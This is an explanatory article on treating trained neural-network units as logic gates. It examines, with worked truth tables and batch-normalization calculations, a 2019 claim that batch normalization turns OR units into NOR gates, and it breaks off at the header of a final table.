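# Reading trained neural-network units as logic gates, and how batch normalization changes what a unit computes

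## What do a network unit, a logic gate and batch normalization have in common?

A neural network is made of many small calculating elements called units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, adds up the products and responds according to the size of the total. A logic gate takes inputs that are each true or false and returns true or false by a fixed rule. For example, an OR gate returns true when at least one input is true. A unit is a logic gate if its inputs take only two values and it responds only when the total reaches a cut-off. The weights and the cut-off determine which gate it is. Batch normalization, a step that many networks apply to these totals, subtracts an average and rescales the result. This moves the totals relative to the cut-off, so it can change the gate even if the weights stay the same.

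A gate reading describes a trained unit as a logic gate over its inputs. Training produces long lists of decimal numbers, and a rule such as "true when input 3 or input 7 is true" is far easier for a person to check. A 2019 paper claimed that trained units act as OR gates and that batch normalization turns them into NOR gates. Judging that claim requires some elementary logic and one formula.

### From weighted sum to gate

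Let a unit have inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Its output is

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The multipliers w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The bias b is a constant that raises or lowers the total, and φ is the activation function, which turns the total into the output. The simplest activation is a step function, which outputs 1 when the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With a step function, the bias sets the cut-off, because the unit outputs 1 exactly when the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds −b.

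Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A unit with one input, weight −1 and bias 0.5 computes NOT: input 0 gives a total of 0.5 and output 1, and input 1 gives −0.5 and output 0. With two inputs, A and B, three other gates need only these settings:

- OR (true when at least one input is true): weights 1 and 1, bias −0.5
- AND (true when both are true): weights 1 and 1, bias −1.5
- NOR (true when neither is true): weights −1 and −1, bias 0.5

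The table gives the total for each combination of inputs, followed by the output.

| A | B | OR | AND | NOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 → 0 | −1.5 → 0 | 0.5 → 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 → 1 | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | −1.5 → 0 |

OR and AND have the same weights and differ only in the bias. For every input, the NOR total is the OR total with its sign reversed.

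Different weights and cut-offs can produce the same gate. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, an undated blog post about small trained networks, describes a unit that learned a weight of 1/3 on each of two inputs. Its totals were 0, 0.333, 0.333 and 0.667, and since the post rounds outputs at 0.5, the unit is an AND gate. Any cut-off between 1/3 and 2/3 would have given the same gate, and so would weights of 1 with a cut-off of 1.5. A small shift in the cut-off therefore leaves the gate unchanged, but a larger one changes it abruptly.

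Most trained networks replace the step with another function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With ReLU, the OR unit above outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. It can still be called an OR gate if any positive output counts as true, but that treats 0.5 and 1.5 as the same value, although the next layer receives an input three times as large in the second case. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* makes the same reservation about treating its own units as two-valued, especially in networks with several layers.

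### What one unit cannot compute

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No choice of weights lets a single step unit compute it. Dehghani (2026) gives the standard proof in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, a textbook chapter on early neural models. Call the unit's cut-off t. The truth-table row (0,0) must be false, so t cannot be negative. The rows (1,0) and (0,1) must be true, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit returns true on (1,1), where XOR is false.

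The four combinations of two inputs can be drawn as the corners of a square. A unit returns true on one side of a straight line and false on the other. The two true corners of XOR are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the two false corners, and a single unit cannot compute XOR. Functions for which a separating line exists (or, with more inputs, a flat surface) are called linearly separable functions or threshold functions.

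There is also a quick test that works for any number of inputs. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) states the theorem that a function is a threshold function exactly when no set of true points has the same sum as an equally large set of false points, with repeats allowed. If two such sets had equal sums, any weights would give them equal totals, but every true point must clear the cut-off and no false point may. XOR fails the test because its true points (1,0) and (0,1) add up to (1,1), and so do its false points (0,0) and (1,1). XNOR, which is true when both inputs agree, fails for the same reason, with the true and false points swapped.

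Those two are the only functions of two inputs that a single unit cannot compute. A truth table with four rows allows 2⁴ = 16 functions, which leaves 14 that a unit can compute. Two of these are constant, and a unit computes them with zero weights and a suitable bias. Four copy or negate one input and ignore the other. The remaining eight, which include AND, OR, NOR and NAND (the negation of AND), have a single row whose output differs from the other three, and a line can always separate one corner of a square from the rest.

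The proportion of Boolean functions that are linearly separable falls quickly as inputs are added, from 104 of 256 with three inputs to 1,882 of 65,536 with four. A single unit with many inputs can therefore compute only a small fraction of the possible functions.

All of this assumes an activation that never falls as the total rises, like the step function or ReLU. An activation that rises and falls can cross the cut-off more than once. For example, a unit with a cosine activation, weights of π on both inputs and a bias of π outputs −1, 1, 1 and −1, which is XOR if positive counts as true. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* describes several such activations and one designed for the purpose, but notes that the changes of direction seem to make it harder to find good solutions during training.

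With ordinary activations, XOR takes two layers. In the first layer, one unit computes A OR B and another computes A AND B. A third unit, in the second layer, gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with a bias of −0.5, so it returns true when A OR B is true and A AND B is false.

### Threshold gates and the special place of NOR

OR and AND are both threshold gates. A threshold gate, or k-of-n gate, is true when at least k of its n inputs are true, where some inputs may enter negated. OR is the case k = 1, AND is the case k = n, and values of k in between give gates such as "at least 3 of 5", a majority vote. A unit computes a k-of-n gate without negations if all its weights are 1 and its bias is 0.5 − k. Changing an input's weight to −1 and raising the bias by 1 negates that input. NOR is an AND gate with every input negated, so its n weights are all −1 and its bias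 is 0.5, as in the example above.

A unit with unequal weights can compute functions that a k-of-n gate cannot. For example, a unit with weights 2, 1 and 1 on inputs A, B and C and a bias of −1.5 computes "A, or both B and C". This is a threshold function but not a k-of-n gate, because A counts double. Trained units generally have unequal weights, so a k-of-n description of one should be treated as an approximation until someone checks it on every combination of inputs.

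A set of gates is functionally complete when copies of them, wired together, can produce every Boolean function, meaning every rule that assigns true or false to each combination of two-valued inputs. AND, OR and NOT together are complete because any function's truth table can be turned into a circuit. For each row where the function is true, we use an AND gate and negate the inputs that are 0 in that row, so that the gate outputs 1 only for that row. An OR gate then combines the outputs of these AND gates. Dehghani points out that this construction proves only that a circuit exists: the number of AND gates can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the construction gives no method by which a network could learn the circuit.

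NOR is complete by itself:

- NOT A = A NOR A
- A OR B = (A NOR B) NOR (A NOR B)
- A AND B = (A NOR A) NOR (B NOR B)

The Apollo Guidance Computer contained only NOR gates, about 5,600 of them in its later versions. NAND is the only other two-input gate that is complete.

OR, by contrast, is monotone, meaning that its output never falls when an input rises. AND is monotone too, and so is any circuit built from monotone gates, so no arrangement of OR and AND gates can compute NOT. With OR gates alone, extra layers add nothing, because an OR of ORs is just a single OR with more inputs. It would therefore matter if trained units turned out to be NOR gates rather than OR gates, because a deep enough network of NOR gates can compute any function a truth table can express. However, this completeness gives no reason to expect that training produces NOR gates.

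### Which level counts as true

So far 1 has meant true and 0 false, but the arithmetic doesn't require this. The person reading a step unit chooses whether its high or low output level means true, and this choice is called the polarity.

The output of the OR unit above is high when at least one input is high. This description uses no logical words, and it fits four gates, depending on how high and low are labeled.

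| Input level called true | Output level called true | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | OR |
| high | low | NOR |
| low | high | NAND |
| low | low | AND |

The last row is De Morgan's law: A AND B is the same as NOT (NOT A OR NOT B). If low means "true" for both the inputs and the output of an OR gate, the output is "true" only when both inputs are "true". The law extends to threshold gates, where swapping "true" and "false" on the inputs and output turns a k-of-n gate into an (n − k + 1)-of-n gate, so a 2-of-3 majority vote is unchanged.

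The second row needs some caution because an OR unit becomes a NOR unit if the reader relabels its output, with no change to the network. Calling a unit a NOR gate is therefore incomplete without specifying which levels count as true. Dehghani calls the logical description of a unit "a formal semantics assigned by an analyst". That seems right, though the analyst's choices are limited, since no relabelling turns OR into XOR.

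The practice of describing neurons by logical rules goes back to Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, who published a logical calculus of nerve nets in 1943. They studied how to find the propositions that a given net's activity realizes, and how to construct a net for a given logical expression. Reading a trained network as gates is the first of these tasks, applied to a net that nobody designed. As Dehghani explains, McCulloch and Pitts's unit counted its excitatory inputs against a threshold, and any active inhibitory input vetoed the response. The weighted sum in modern units is a later generalization, and it reproduces the veto only if the negative weights are large enough in magnitude. For example, with two excitatory inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 1, an inhibitory weight of −2 blocks the response when all three inputs are active, but a weight of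 −1 does not.

### Batch normalization

Networks usually train on batches, small groups of examples that the computer processes together. Take one unit and let s be its weighted sum for one example in the batch. Batch normalization replaces s by

BN(s) = γ · (s − μ) / σ + β

The batch mean μ is the average of that unit's sums over the batch, and the batch standard deviation σ measures their spread. Software adds a tiny constant to the variance before taking the root so that σ is never zero. Along with its weights, the network learns two numbers per unit, the scale γ and the shift β. These start at 1 and 0 by default, according to the *BatchNorm1d* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library.

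Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training. As the early layers of a network change during training, the values that reach the later layers drift, and the method was meant to hold the mean and spread of those values steady. On one image classifier, they reported the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. They included γ and β so that normalization would not limit what a unit can represent. Setting γ = σ and β = μ gives back the original sum.

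If a unit adds a bias to every sum, the batch mean rises by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the bias again. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore drop the bias and let β take over its role. But only the bias distinguished the OR unit from the AND unit above, so the two units become identical when normalization uses the same batch, γ and β for both. Whether a unit computes OR or AND now depends on β, γ, μ and σ, and μ and σ come from the data.

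In training mode, batch normalization computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch, so the output for one example depends on the other examples in the batch. For instance, a unit with weights 1 and 1 and no bias has the sum s = 1 when exactly one input is true. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the normalized value of that sum varies by batch. In a batch with sums 0, 1, 2 and 2, the mean is 1.25, the standard deviation is about 0.83, and the normalized value is −0.30. In a batch with sums 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the normalized value is 1.73. A step unit therefore returns false for the example in the first batch and true in the second.

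Ioffe and Szegedy wanted a trained network's output to depend only on its input, so in inference mode batch normalization uses fixed values of μ and σ. They obtain these values by running several training batches through the trained network and averaging the statistics. By default, PyTorch keeps a running average during training, weighting each new batch 10% and the old average 90%. It also has a setting that turns off the stored averages, so the layer uses batch statistics even in evaluation. With μ and σ fixed, the formula is a straight line in s, and for a unit with a two-valued output the four numbers reduce to a single cut-off, the folded threshold.

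Batch normalization can also be placed at different points in the network. Ioffe and Szegedy put it before the activation, between the weighted sum and φ. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, mentions later experiments that put it right after the activation, and *Batch Normalization Preconditioning for Neural Network Training* (2021) calls the two layouts pre-activation and post-activation batch normalization. When a unit is read as a gate, normalizing before the activation moves the sums relative to the unit's cut-off, whereas after the activation the unit's output is already determined and normalization changes only the numbers that the next layer receives. For example, if a step unit returns 1 for three examples out of four, then post-activation normalization with γ = 1 and β = 0 gives the next layer about 0.58 in place of 1 and −1.73 in place of 0.

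The layouts also differ in untrained networks. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) proves two theorems about deep ReLU networks at initialization, when the weights are still random. Such a network can favour one class over the others. Normalization after the activation pushes its predictions towards an even split between classes, whereas normalization before the activation leaves a mild imbalance but stops it from growing with depth.

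## Where does the claim that trained units act as NOR gates come from?

The claim is a by-product of research into how much of a network's ability depends on which units are connected and how much on the sizes of its weights. In *Learning Digital Circuits*, Agrawal and Karlupia (2019) trained image classifiers in which every connection was either present, with a weight of 1, or absent. Over 99% of the connections disappeared during training, yet the networks recognized handwritten digits almost as well as ordinary ones. While looking for an explanation, they concluded that "each neuron acts like a NOR gate".

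### A cheaper search for good wiring

The work builds on *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, in which Gaier and Ha (2019) asked whether wiring alone can encode the solution to a task. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and tested the network with six values of that weight between −2 and 2. An evolutionary search then varied the best networks by adding units, adding connections or changing activation functions, and favoured small networks that did well on average over the six values.

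Most of Gaier and Ha's tasks involved control, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but they also tried MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, which they shrank to 16 × 16. The resulting network had 1,849 connections. It classified 91.9% of the test images correctly with the best shared weight and 82.0% on average with a random one, though accuracy varied widely between random weights. For comparison, they report 91.6% for a linear classifier, which has no hidden units.

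The weights mattered as well as the wiring. Gaier and Ha found that the networks failed in the control tasks when each connection had its own random weight, which led them to conclude that consistent signs matter more than the weights' exact sizes. Units in their networks could also use any of ten activation functions, including one that reverses the sign of its input, so negation was built in.

This kind of search is slow. The MNIST run used a population of 960 networks over 4,096 generations. Agrawal and Karlupia wanted to find good wiring by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

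### Training weights that can only be 0 or 1

Gradient descent cannot make a small change to a weight that has only two possible values. *BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015) had already avoided this problem by storing a real number for every weight and using a two-valued version of it to compute the network's output and the gradients. Gradient descent makes its small changes to the stored number, and the two-valued weight changes only when they add up to move the stored number across a cut-off.

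Agrawal and Karlupia convert the stored number for each connection to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 if it is below. A connection with a stored number of 0.48 is absent, but a correction of 0.03 raises the number to 0.51 and the connection appears. Training can therefore remove and restore connections without a separate pruning step.

The original method used weights of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. In a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, Courbariaux and colleagues measured an error of 1.29% on MNIST, against 1.30% for the same network with real-valued weights, so restricting the weights to two values did not increase the error in that test. But a single unit needs negative weights to compute NOT or NOR, because with weights of 0 and 1 it can only ignore an input or add it.

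The input pixels in *Learning Digital Circuits* are also 0 or 1, the units have no bias, and the activation is tanh, an S-shaped function that maps 0 to 0 and levels off at 1 for large positive totals. The network has three hidden layers of 2,048 units each, with batch normalization.

Agrawal and Karlupia report the share of each layer's weights that ended at 0 on MNIST. Multiplying the remaining share by the number of possible inputs gives the average fan-in (the number of inputs a unit uses).

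| Layer | Possible inputs per unit | Weights at 0 | Average fan-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 784 | 99.36% | about 5 |
| Second hidden layer | 2,048 | 99.49% | about 10 |
| Third hidden layer | 2,048 | 99.33% | about 14 |
| Output layer | 2,048 | 95.56% | about 91 |

Of roughly 10 million possible connections, about 61,000 remain. That is about 33 times as many as in the network that Gaier and Ha evolved, but the hidden units have few enough inputs to make reading them as gates attractive, because a person can understand a rule over five pixels. However, the averages don't show the spread, and some units may have far more inputs than others.

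### The argument from OR to NOR

The argument begins with a unit without batch normalization. Its inputs and weights are all 0 or 1, so its total is the number of connected inputs that are active. The output is 0 when none are active and positive otherwise, and tanh keeps it from rising above 1. Agrawal and Karlupia therefore treat the unit as an OR gate.

As with ReLU units, this is correct only if every positive output counts as true, since one active input does not saturate the unit. One active input gives tanh(1) = 0.76, two give 0.96, and three give 0.995. The difference grows in deeper layers. If a second-layer unit receives a single input of 0.76, it outputs 0.64. A third-layer unit that receives only this 0.64 outputs 0.57, so a "true" output in that layer can be anything from 0.57 to 1.

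Agrawal and Karlupia found that a network without batch normalization did little better than chance. We would expect this from layers of OR gates, because an OR of ORs is just a larger OR. With the fan-ins in the table, a unit in the third hidden layer would have about 5 × 10 × 14 = 700 paths back to the pixels. Some of these paths lead to the same pixel, but an OR over several hundred pixels is true for nearly every image of a digit, so it carries almost no information about which digit it is.

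The cause could also be unrelated to logic. Gradient descent works only if a unit's output changes when its total changes. If a unit has ten inputs that are all close to 1, its total is close to 10, where tanh is almost perfectly flat, with a slope of about 0.000000008. Corrections passed back through such a unit nearly vanish, so the layers before it stop learning. A network could fail this way even if some setting of its weights would have solved the task. The near-chance result therefore shows that the network needs something batch normalization provides, but it doesn't show that the missing part is negation.

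Agrawal and Karlupia then say that batch normalization can turn the OR into a NOR, depending on the batch mean. If a unit outputs values near 1 for most examples, its mean is near 1, and they say that normalization acts as a NOT. If the mean is near 0, they say that normalization leaves the OR as it is. The mean alone does not justify this step, because subtracting it does not by itself exchange high and low values, which takes a negative scale γ.

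Their reasoning also allows for two kinds of unit, ORs with a low mean and NORs with a high mean. Their argument doesn't fully support the claim in their abstract that each neuron acts like a NOR gate.

### Replacing batch normalization with negation

Agrawal and Karlupia tested the explanation that batch normalization helps because it supplies a NOT. If that is correct, a network with an explicit NOT in place of batch normalization should perform about as well. They tried two versions of the explicit NOT. Hard negation replaces the output x of every unit with 1 − x. Soft negation uses a number α, learned during training, to set how far the output is negated, so the network can either keep a value or reverse it.

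They ran the comparison on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images in the same format, also with ten classes. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Real-valued weights | 98.1% | 89.5% |
| Weights of 0 and 1, batch normalization | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Weights of 0 and 1, hard negation | 81.5% | 52.9% |
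| Weights of 0 and 1, soft negation | 86.0% | 53.3% |

Negation clearly helps. The network with neither normalization nor negation did little better than guessing among ten classes, which gives about 10% accuracy. Measured from that 10%, hard negation recovers about 82% of batch normalization's gain on MNIST, and soft negation about 88%. On Fashion-MNIST, each recovers about 59%.

The rest of the gain from batch normalization is considerable, since the network with soft negation still makes more than four times as many errors on MNIST as the one with batch normalization (14.0% against 3.3%). Both negation networks are less accurate than the linear classifier listed by Gaier and Ha (91.6% accuracy), which can use real-valued and negative weights but has no hidden layers. NOR gates can be combined to compute any Boolean function, but this evidently guarantees little about what training will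 find.

We think the test supports the claim that a network restricted to weights of 0 and 1 benefits a great deal from some form of negation. It is weaker evidence that batch normalization provides that negation, because batch normalization also centres and rescales the values in a layer, which can keep the totals in the range where tanh responds and training can proceed. Losing the rescaling could explain the shortfall of 10 to 30 percentage points in networks that use 1 − x instead, as well as some of the original difference between success and near-chance performance.

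The comparison may also be biased against the NOR hypothesis, because hard negation does not produce exact NOR gates. A unit with one active input outputs 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, where a NOR gate would output 0. If a unit in the next layer has ten inputs, about the average for the second hidden layer, and each is 0.24, all ten should count as false and a NOR gate would return true. But the inputs sum to 2.4, tanh maps this to 0.98, and negation gives 0.02, which is false. It is unknown how often this happened in the trained networks. Units with a sharper activation might have come closer to the accuracy of batch normalization.

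In the soft version, the values of α ended training at 0 or 1, so negation was either complete or absent. This also fits the idea of distinct OR and NOR units. It does not show that a network with batch normalization divides its units in the same way, because soft negation allowed no other operation.

A more direct test would have been to keep batch normalization but hold γ above zero, which prevents the reversal and leaves the centring and rescaling in place. If accuracy stayed near 96.7%, negation would not be the explanation. Even a count of the units with a negative γ would have helped, but Agrawal and Karlupia report no values of γ.

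They also did not check the truth table of any unit. This would have been easy in the first hidden layer, where a unit with five inputs has 2⁵ = 32 input combinations. Because all its weights are equal, its output depends only on how many inputs are active, which leaves six cases. Deeper layers are harder to check because their inputs are no longer exactly 0 or 1. The claim that trained units are NOR gates is thus based on an argument about the batch mean and on the accuracy of networks in which something else replaced batch normalization.

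### Changing the weights of a finished network

Like Gaier and Ha, Agrawal and Karlupia wanted wiring that works whatever the size of the weights. They gave all the surviving connections a different constant weight and reported that the networks could still perform their tasks without explicit tuning. They call such networks weight invariant.

However, they left batch normalization free to adapt during this test, and it can absorb much of the change. Suppose that normalization comes before the activation and that every weight into a unit is multiplied by a positive constant c. Every total s becomes cs, the batch mean becomes cμ and the batch standard deviation becomes cσ. Then

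(cs − cμ) / (cσ) = (s − μ) / σ

and the constant cancels. In this layout the output would be the same for any positive constant and any wiring, good or bad (apart from the tiny number that keeps σ above zero). Courbariaux and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for using batch normalization, because it reduces the effect of the scale of the weights.

The cancellation is not exact if normalization comes after tanh, because changing the constant changes how quickly the unit saturates. With a weight of 3, one active input gives 0.995, so the unit is very close to an OR gate. With a weight of 0.1, one, two and three active inputs give about 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29, so the output is roughly proportional to the number of active inputs. Batch normalization can rescale either set of values to the same spread. If a network performed equally well with both weights, this would suggest that its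 accuracy does not depend on its units being OR gates, which would weaken the case for reading them as gates.

In either layout, the test is easier to pass than Gaier and Ha's. Their networks had no normalization to compensate for a new weight, and the networks' accuracy with a random shared weight was well below their best.

### How the result compares, and what came after

Agrawal and Karlupia compared their results with weight-agnostic networks and with supermasks, which Zhou, Lan and colleagues had described a few months earlier in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019). A supermask is a pattern of zeros and ones that deletes some connections of a random, untrained network and leaves the others unchanged. With the right pattern, the network performs far better than chance even though its weights are untrained.

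The comparison sets 96.7% accuracy on MNIST, for the networks with weights of 0 and 1, against 86.3% for supermasks. The 86.3% comes from a mask that Zhou and colleagues chose by a simple rule. They trained a network, kept the connections whose weights had become large without changing sign, and gave each of these a constant weight with its original sign. In the same paper, they also trained masks directly by gradient descent, which gave between 95.3% and 98.0%, against 97.7% for ordinary training of the weights. The 96.7% in *Learning Digital Circuits* is within the range for these learned masks, so it is unremarkable compared with them.

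The learned masks are also the closer comparison in method. Agrawal and Karlupia in effect trained a mask over a network whose weights are all 1, with the stored real numbers determining which connections stay. The main difference is that the networks of Zhou and colleagues had both positive and negative weights, so a mask could give a unit a negated input by keeping a negative connection. The networks in *Learning Digital Circuits* had no negative weights, so any negation had to come from batch normalization. The question of whether normalization acts as a NOT arises from this restriction, which most trained networks do not share.

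The paper dates from August 2019 and was last revised in May 2020. It seems to have had little direct influence. Non-exhaustive searches by title, authors and claim found no later paper that cites it or repeats its experiments.

Research on masks continued without the NOR claim. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a method that scores every connection, uses only the highest-scoring ones, and trains the scores while the random weights stay fixed. It also distinguishes supermasks, which suit one particular set of random weights, from Gaier and Ha's weight-agnostic networks, which should work with many values of a shared weight. *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, 2021) extends the approach to finding accurate binary networks by pruning random ones.

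Sreenivasan, Rajput and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Nearly Everything within Random Binary Networks*, proved that pruning can make a random network with weights of −1 and 1 approximate any target network as closely as desired. The random network needs to be only modestly wider and deeper than the target, by a factor that grows with powers of logarithms. A result this general requires negative weights, because a tanh network with weights of only 0 and 1 is monotone, however it is pruned.

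Researchers have also continued to develop ways of learning digital circuits that do not require anyone to interpret the units afterwards. For example, the 2025 paper *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* describes a way to learn the wiring between logic gates and then shrink the circuit, partly by proving that some of its parts are logically equivalent.

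## Can batch normalization really turn an OR into a NOR?

Batch normalization turns an OR into a NOR only if the learned scale γ is negative. With a positive γ, it moves a unit's two output levels but never reverses their order, whatever the batch mean. In *Learning Digital Circuits*, Agrawal and Karlupia base their argument on a high batch mean instead. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, tests that step. Like their argument, it places normalization after tanh.

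### The two levels after normalization

Suppose that a unit outputs 1 ("on") for a fraction p of the examples in a batch and 0 ("off") for the rest, and that γ = 1 and β = 0. The batch mean is then p. An output of 1 lies 1 − p above the mean and an output of 0 lies p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The batch standard deviation is the square root of this. Dividing the two distances by it gives the new levels:

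- on: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)
- off: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

If the unit is on for 90% of the examples, the on level becomes +0.33 and the off level becomes −3. If it is on for 10%, the levels become +3 and −0.33. The on level is positive and the off level is negative whenever the fraction p of examples that turn the unit on is between 0 and 1, so the off level is never above the on level, as a NOT would require.

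Batch normalization with a positive γ also preserves the order of real tanh outputs, which take more than two values. If output a is larger than output b, then (a − μ)/σ is larger than (b − μ)/σ, because both have the same μ and σ, and σ is positive. Multiplying by a positive γ and adding β keeps that order. In inference mode, batch normalization is a straight line with slope γ/σ, so only a negative γ can reverse the order.

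The mean does affect which of the two levels lies closer to zero. The rarer output always gets the larger magnitude, so a unit that is nearly always on has a small positive level and a large negative one, which changes what the next unit computes.

### An AND in place of a NOT

Take a unit in the next layer with two such inputs and weights of 1. The table gives its totals.

| Each input is on in | Both on | One on | Both off | Total is positive when |
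|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of examples | 0.67 | −2.67 | −6 | both are on (AND) |
| 10% of examples | 6 | 2.67 | −0.67 | at least one is on (OR) |

A high mean therefore turns the next unit from an OR into an AND, with no negation anywhere. The same calculation works for n inputs that are each on in a fraction p of the examples. If k of them are on, the total is

k√((1 − p)/p) − (n − k)√(p/(1 − p)) = (k − np) / √(p(1 − p))

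On average, np inputs are on, so the total is positive when more than np are on. With ten inputs, about the average fan-in of the second hidden layer in the 2019 network, the unit needs one input on if p = 0.05, six if p = 0.5 and all ten if p = 0.95.

The learned shift β can override this. It adds nβ to the total, so for the two inputs that are on 90% of the time, any β between 1.33 and 3 makes the next unit an OR again. But as long as γ is positive, changing the batch mean and β can only produce threshold gates without negated inputs.

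This suggests that the 2019 network without batch normalization, whose units could only be ORs, may have had near-chance accuracy because it lacked AND rather than NOT. Normalization produces negative values, which make AND possible, and circuits of AND and OR gates can compute every monotone function except the constants. The near-chance accuracy is equally consistent with both explanations.

### When the unit really is a NOR

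On a charitable reading, the original claim counts a strongly negative output as true. An OR unit that is on for 90% of examples outputs −3 after batch normalization exactly when all its inputs are off, so it then computes NOR. This is a choice about which value to call true, like the relabelling in De Morgan's law. It has some appeal because the output with the larger magnitude marks the rarer event.

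However, the relabelling does not change the numbers that the next unit adds up. Suppose that unit has weights of 1 on an input A that is on for 10% of examples and an input B that is on for 90%. Under the charitable reading, A computes an OR and B computes a NOR, so the next unit should respond most strongly when A is on and B is off. But in that case A contributes 3 and B contributes −3, so the total is 0. The total is highest, at 3.33, when both are on. B's strong negative value lowers the total, whereas a true NOR would raise it.

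A negative γ does turn an OR into a NOR. With γ = −1, an input that is on for 90% of examples becomes −0.33 when on and +3 when off. If the next unit adds two such inputs, the total is −0.67 when both are on, 2.67 when one is on and 6 when both are off, which is NAND. With inputs that are on for 10% of examples, the totals in the same order are −6, −2.67 and 0.67, which is NOR. In these examples, the mean of the inputs determines whether the unit computes AND or OR, and the sign of γ determines whether the result is negated.

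In *Self-Binarizing Networks*, Lahoud, Achanta and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion about the sign of γ for networks whose units output only two values. They wanted to avoid decimal arithmetic in the finished network, so they replaced batch normalization and the sign function with a comparison against a single cut-off. Dividing an inequality by a negative γ reverses it, so their formula XNORs the result of the comparison with the condition γ > 0, which keeps the result when γ is positive and negates it when γ is negative. If γ is zero, the output is a constant set by β.

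A negative γ has the same effect as reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights. *FINN* (2016), a framework for running binarized networks on hardware, reverses these signs wherever γ is negative so that every unit can use the same "greater than" comparison, which simplifies the circuits. The same change would give the networks in *Learning Digital Circuits* weights of −1, which their design does not allow.

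### What a network without negation can compute

If γ is positive in every unit, the network has no NOR gates. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) proves that if all of a network's weights are zero or positive and its activation never falls as its input rises, then no output can fall when an input rises, whatever the biases. Batch normalization with a positive γ and stored statistics multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant, so the proof still applies. The proof does not cover training mode, where raising one example's value also raises the batch mean and can lower the normalized values of other examples.

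Their proof that such a network cannot compute XOR needs only three inputs. XOR is 0 at (0,0), 1 at (1,0) and 0 at (1,1). The network's output cannot decrease from (1,0) to (1,1), so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 at one of those points, however large the network is. A network that outputs 0.5 for every input is never wrong by more than that. The same reasoning excludes any class that occupies a closed region, such as a disc in the middle of a plane. Along a line running up and to the right through the disc, the output would have to rise on entering the disc and fall on leaving it.

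Wang and colleagues also show that reversing the sign of just one hidden unit's output weight removes the limit for XOR, allowing a network with three hidden units to compute it.

Networks without negation can still compute a large class of functions. *Positive Neural Networks in Discrete Time Implement Monotone-Regular Behaviors* (2015) notes that a positive-weight network can reproduce any circuit of AND and OR gates, with one unit per gate. In *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) found that four layers of step units are enough to approximate any monotone function, although the network may need many more units than one with negative weights. Non-negative weights are far more restrictive with ReLU. Such a network can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, as Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained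 Monotonic Neural Networks*. The 2019 networks avoided this restriction because they used tanh, which levels off at both ends.

### Why layers of NOR gates cannot compute XOR either

Suppose the 2019 claim is right and every unit is a NOR gate. Functional completeness guarantees that a large enough network of NOR gates can compute any Boolean function, provided that any gate can feed any later gate. The 2019 network doesn't meet this condition, because its hidden units are in layers and each layer receives inputs only from the one before.

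Sartor and colleagues state that composing two decreasing functions gives an increasing one, because the reversals cancel, while composing a decreasing function with an increasing one gives a decreasing one. In a layered network where every unit inverts, each path from an input to a given unit passes through the same number of inversions. If that number is even, the unit's output can only rise as the inputs rise, and if it is odd, the output can only fall. Such a network cannot compute XOR at any depth, because raising one input of XOR can raise or lower the output, depending on the other input.

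You can check this by hand for two inputs, A and B. Each row lists every non-constant function that NOR gates can compute from the functions in the row above.

| Layer | Functions available |
|---|---|
| 1 | NOT A, NOT B, A NOR B |
| 2 | A, B, A OR B, A AND B |
| 3 | NOT A, NOT B, A NOR B, A NAND B |
| 4 | A, B, A OR B, A AND B |

The lists alternate from then on, and neither XOR nor XNOR ever appears. The usual way to build XOR from NOR gates starts with A NOR B, then NORs the result with A to get "B and not A". In that circuit, A reaches the same gate by two paths, one with a single inversion and one with two. A layered network cannot do this because A reaches the second layer only through a first-layer unit, which inverts it.

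Inverting every layer can still be useful. Sartor and colleagues proved that a four-layer ReLU network can approximate every monotone function if its weights are all zero or negative, but only convex ones if its weights are positive. Even with the inversions, the network cannot compute functions that both rise and fall.

Mixing signs within a layer removes the limit. Three step units with weights of 1 can then compute XOR. In this example, normalization comes before the activation, and the four input combinations are equally common in the batch. Two units receive the same sum, A + B, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The third unit adds their outputs, giving a sum with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each cell below gives the normalized value and the output.

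| A | B | γ = 1, β = 1 (OR) | γ = −1, β = 1 (NAND) | Third unit, γ = 1, β = 0 (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
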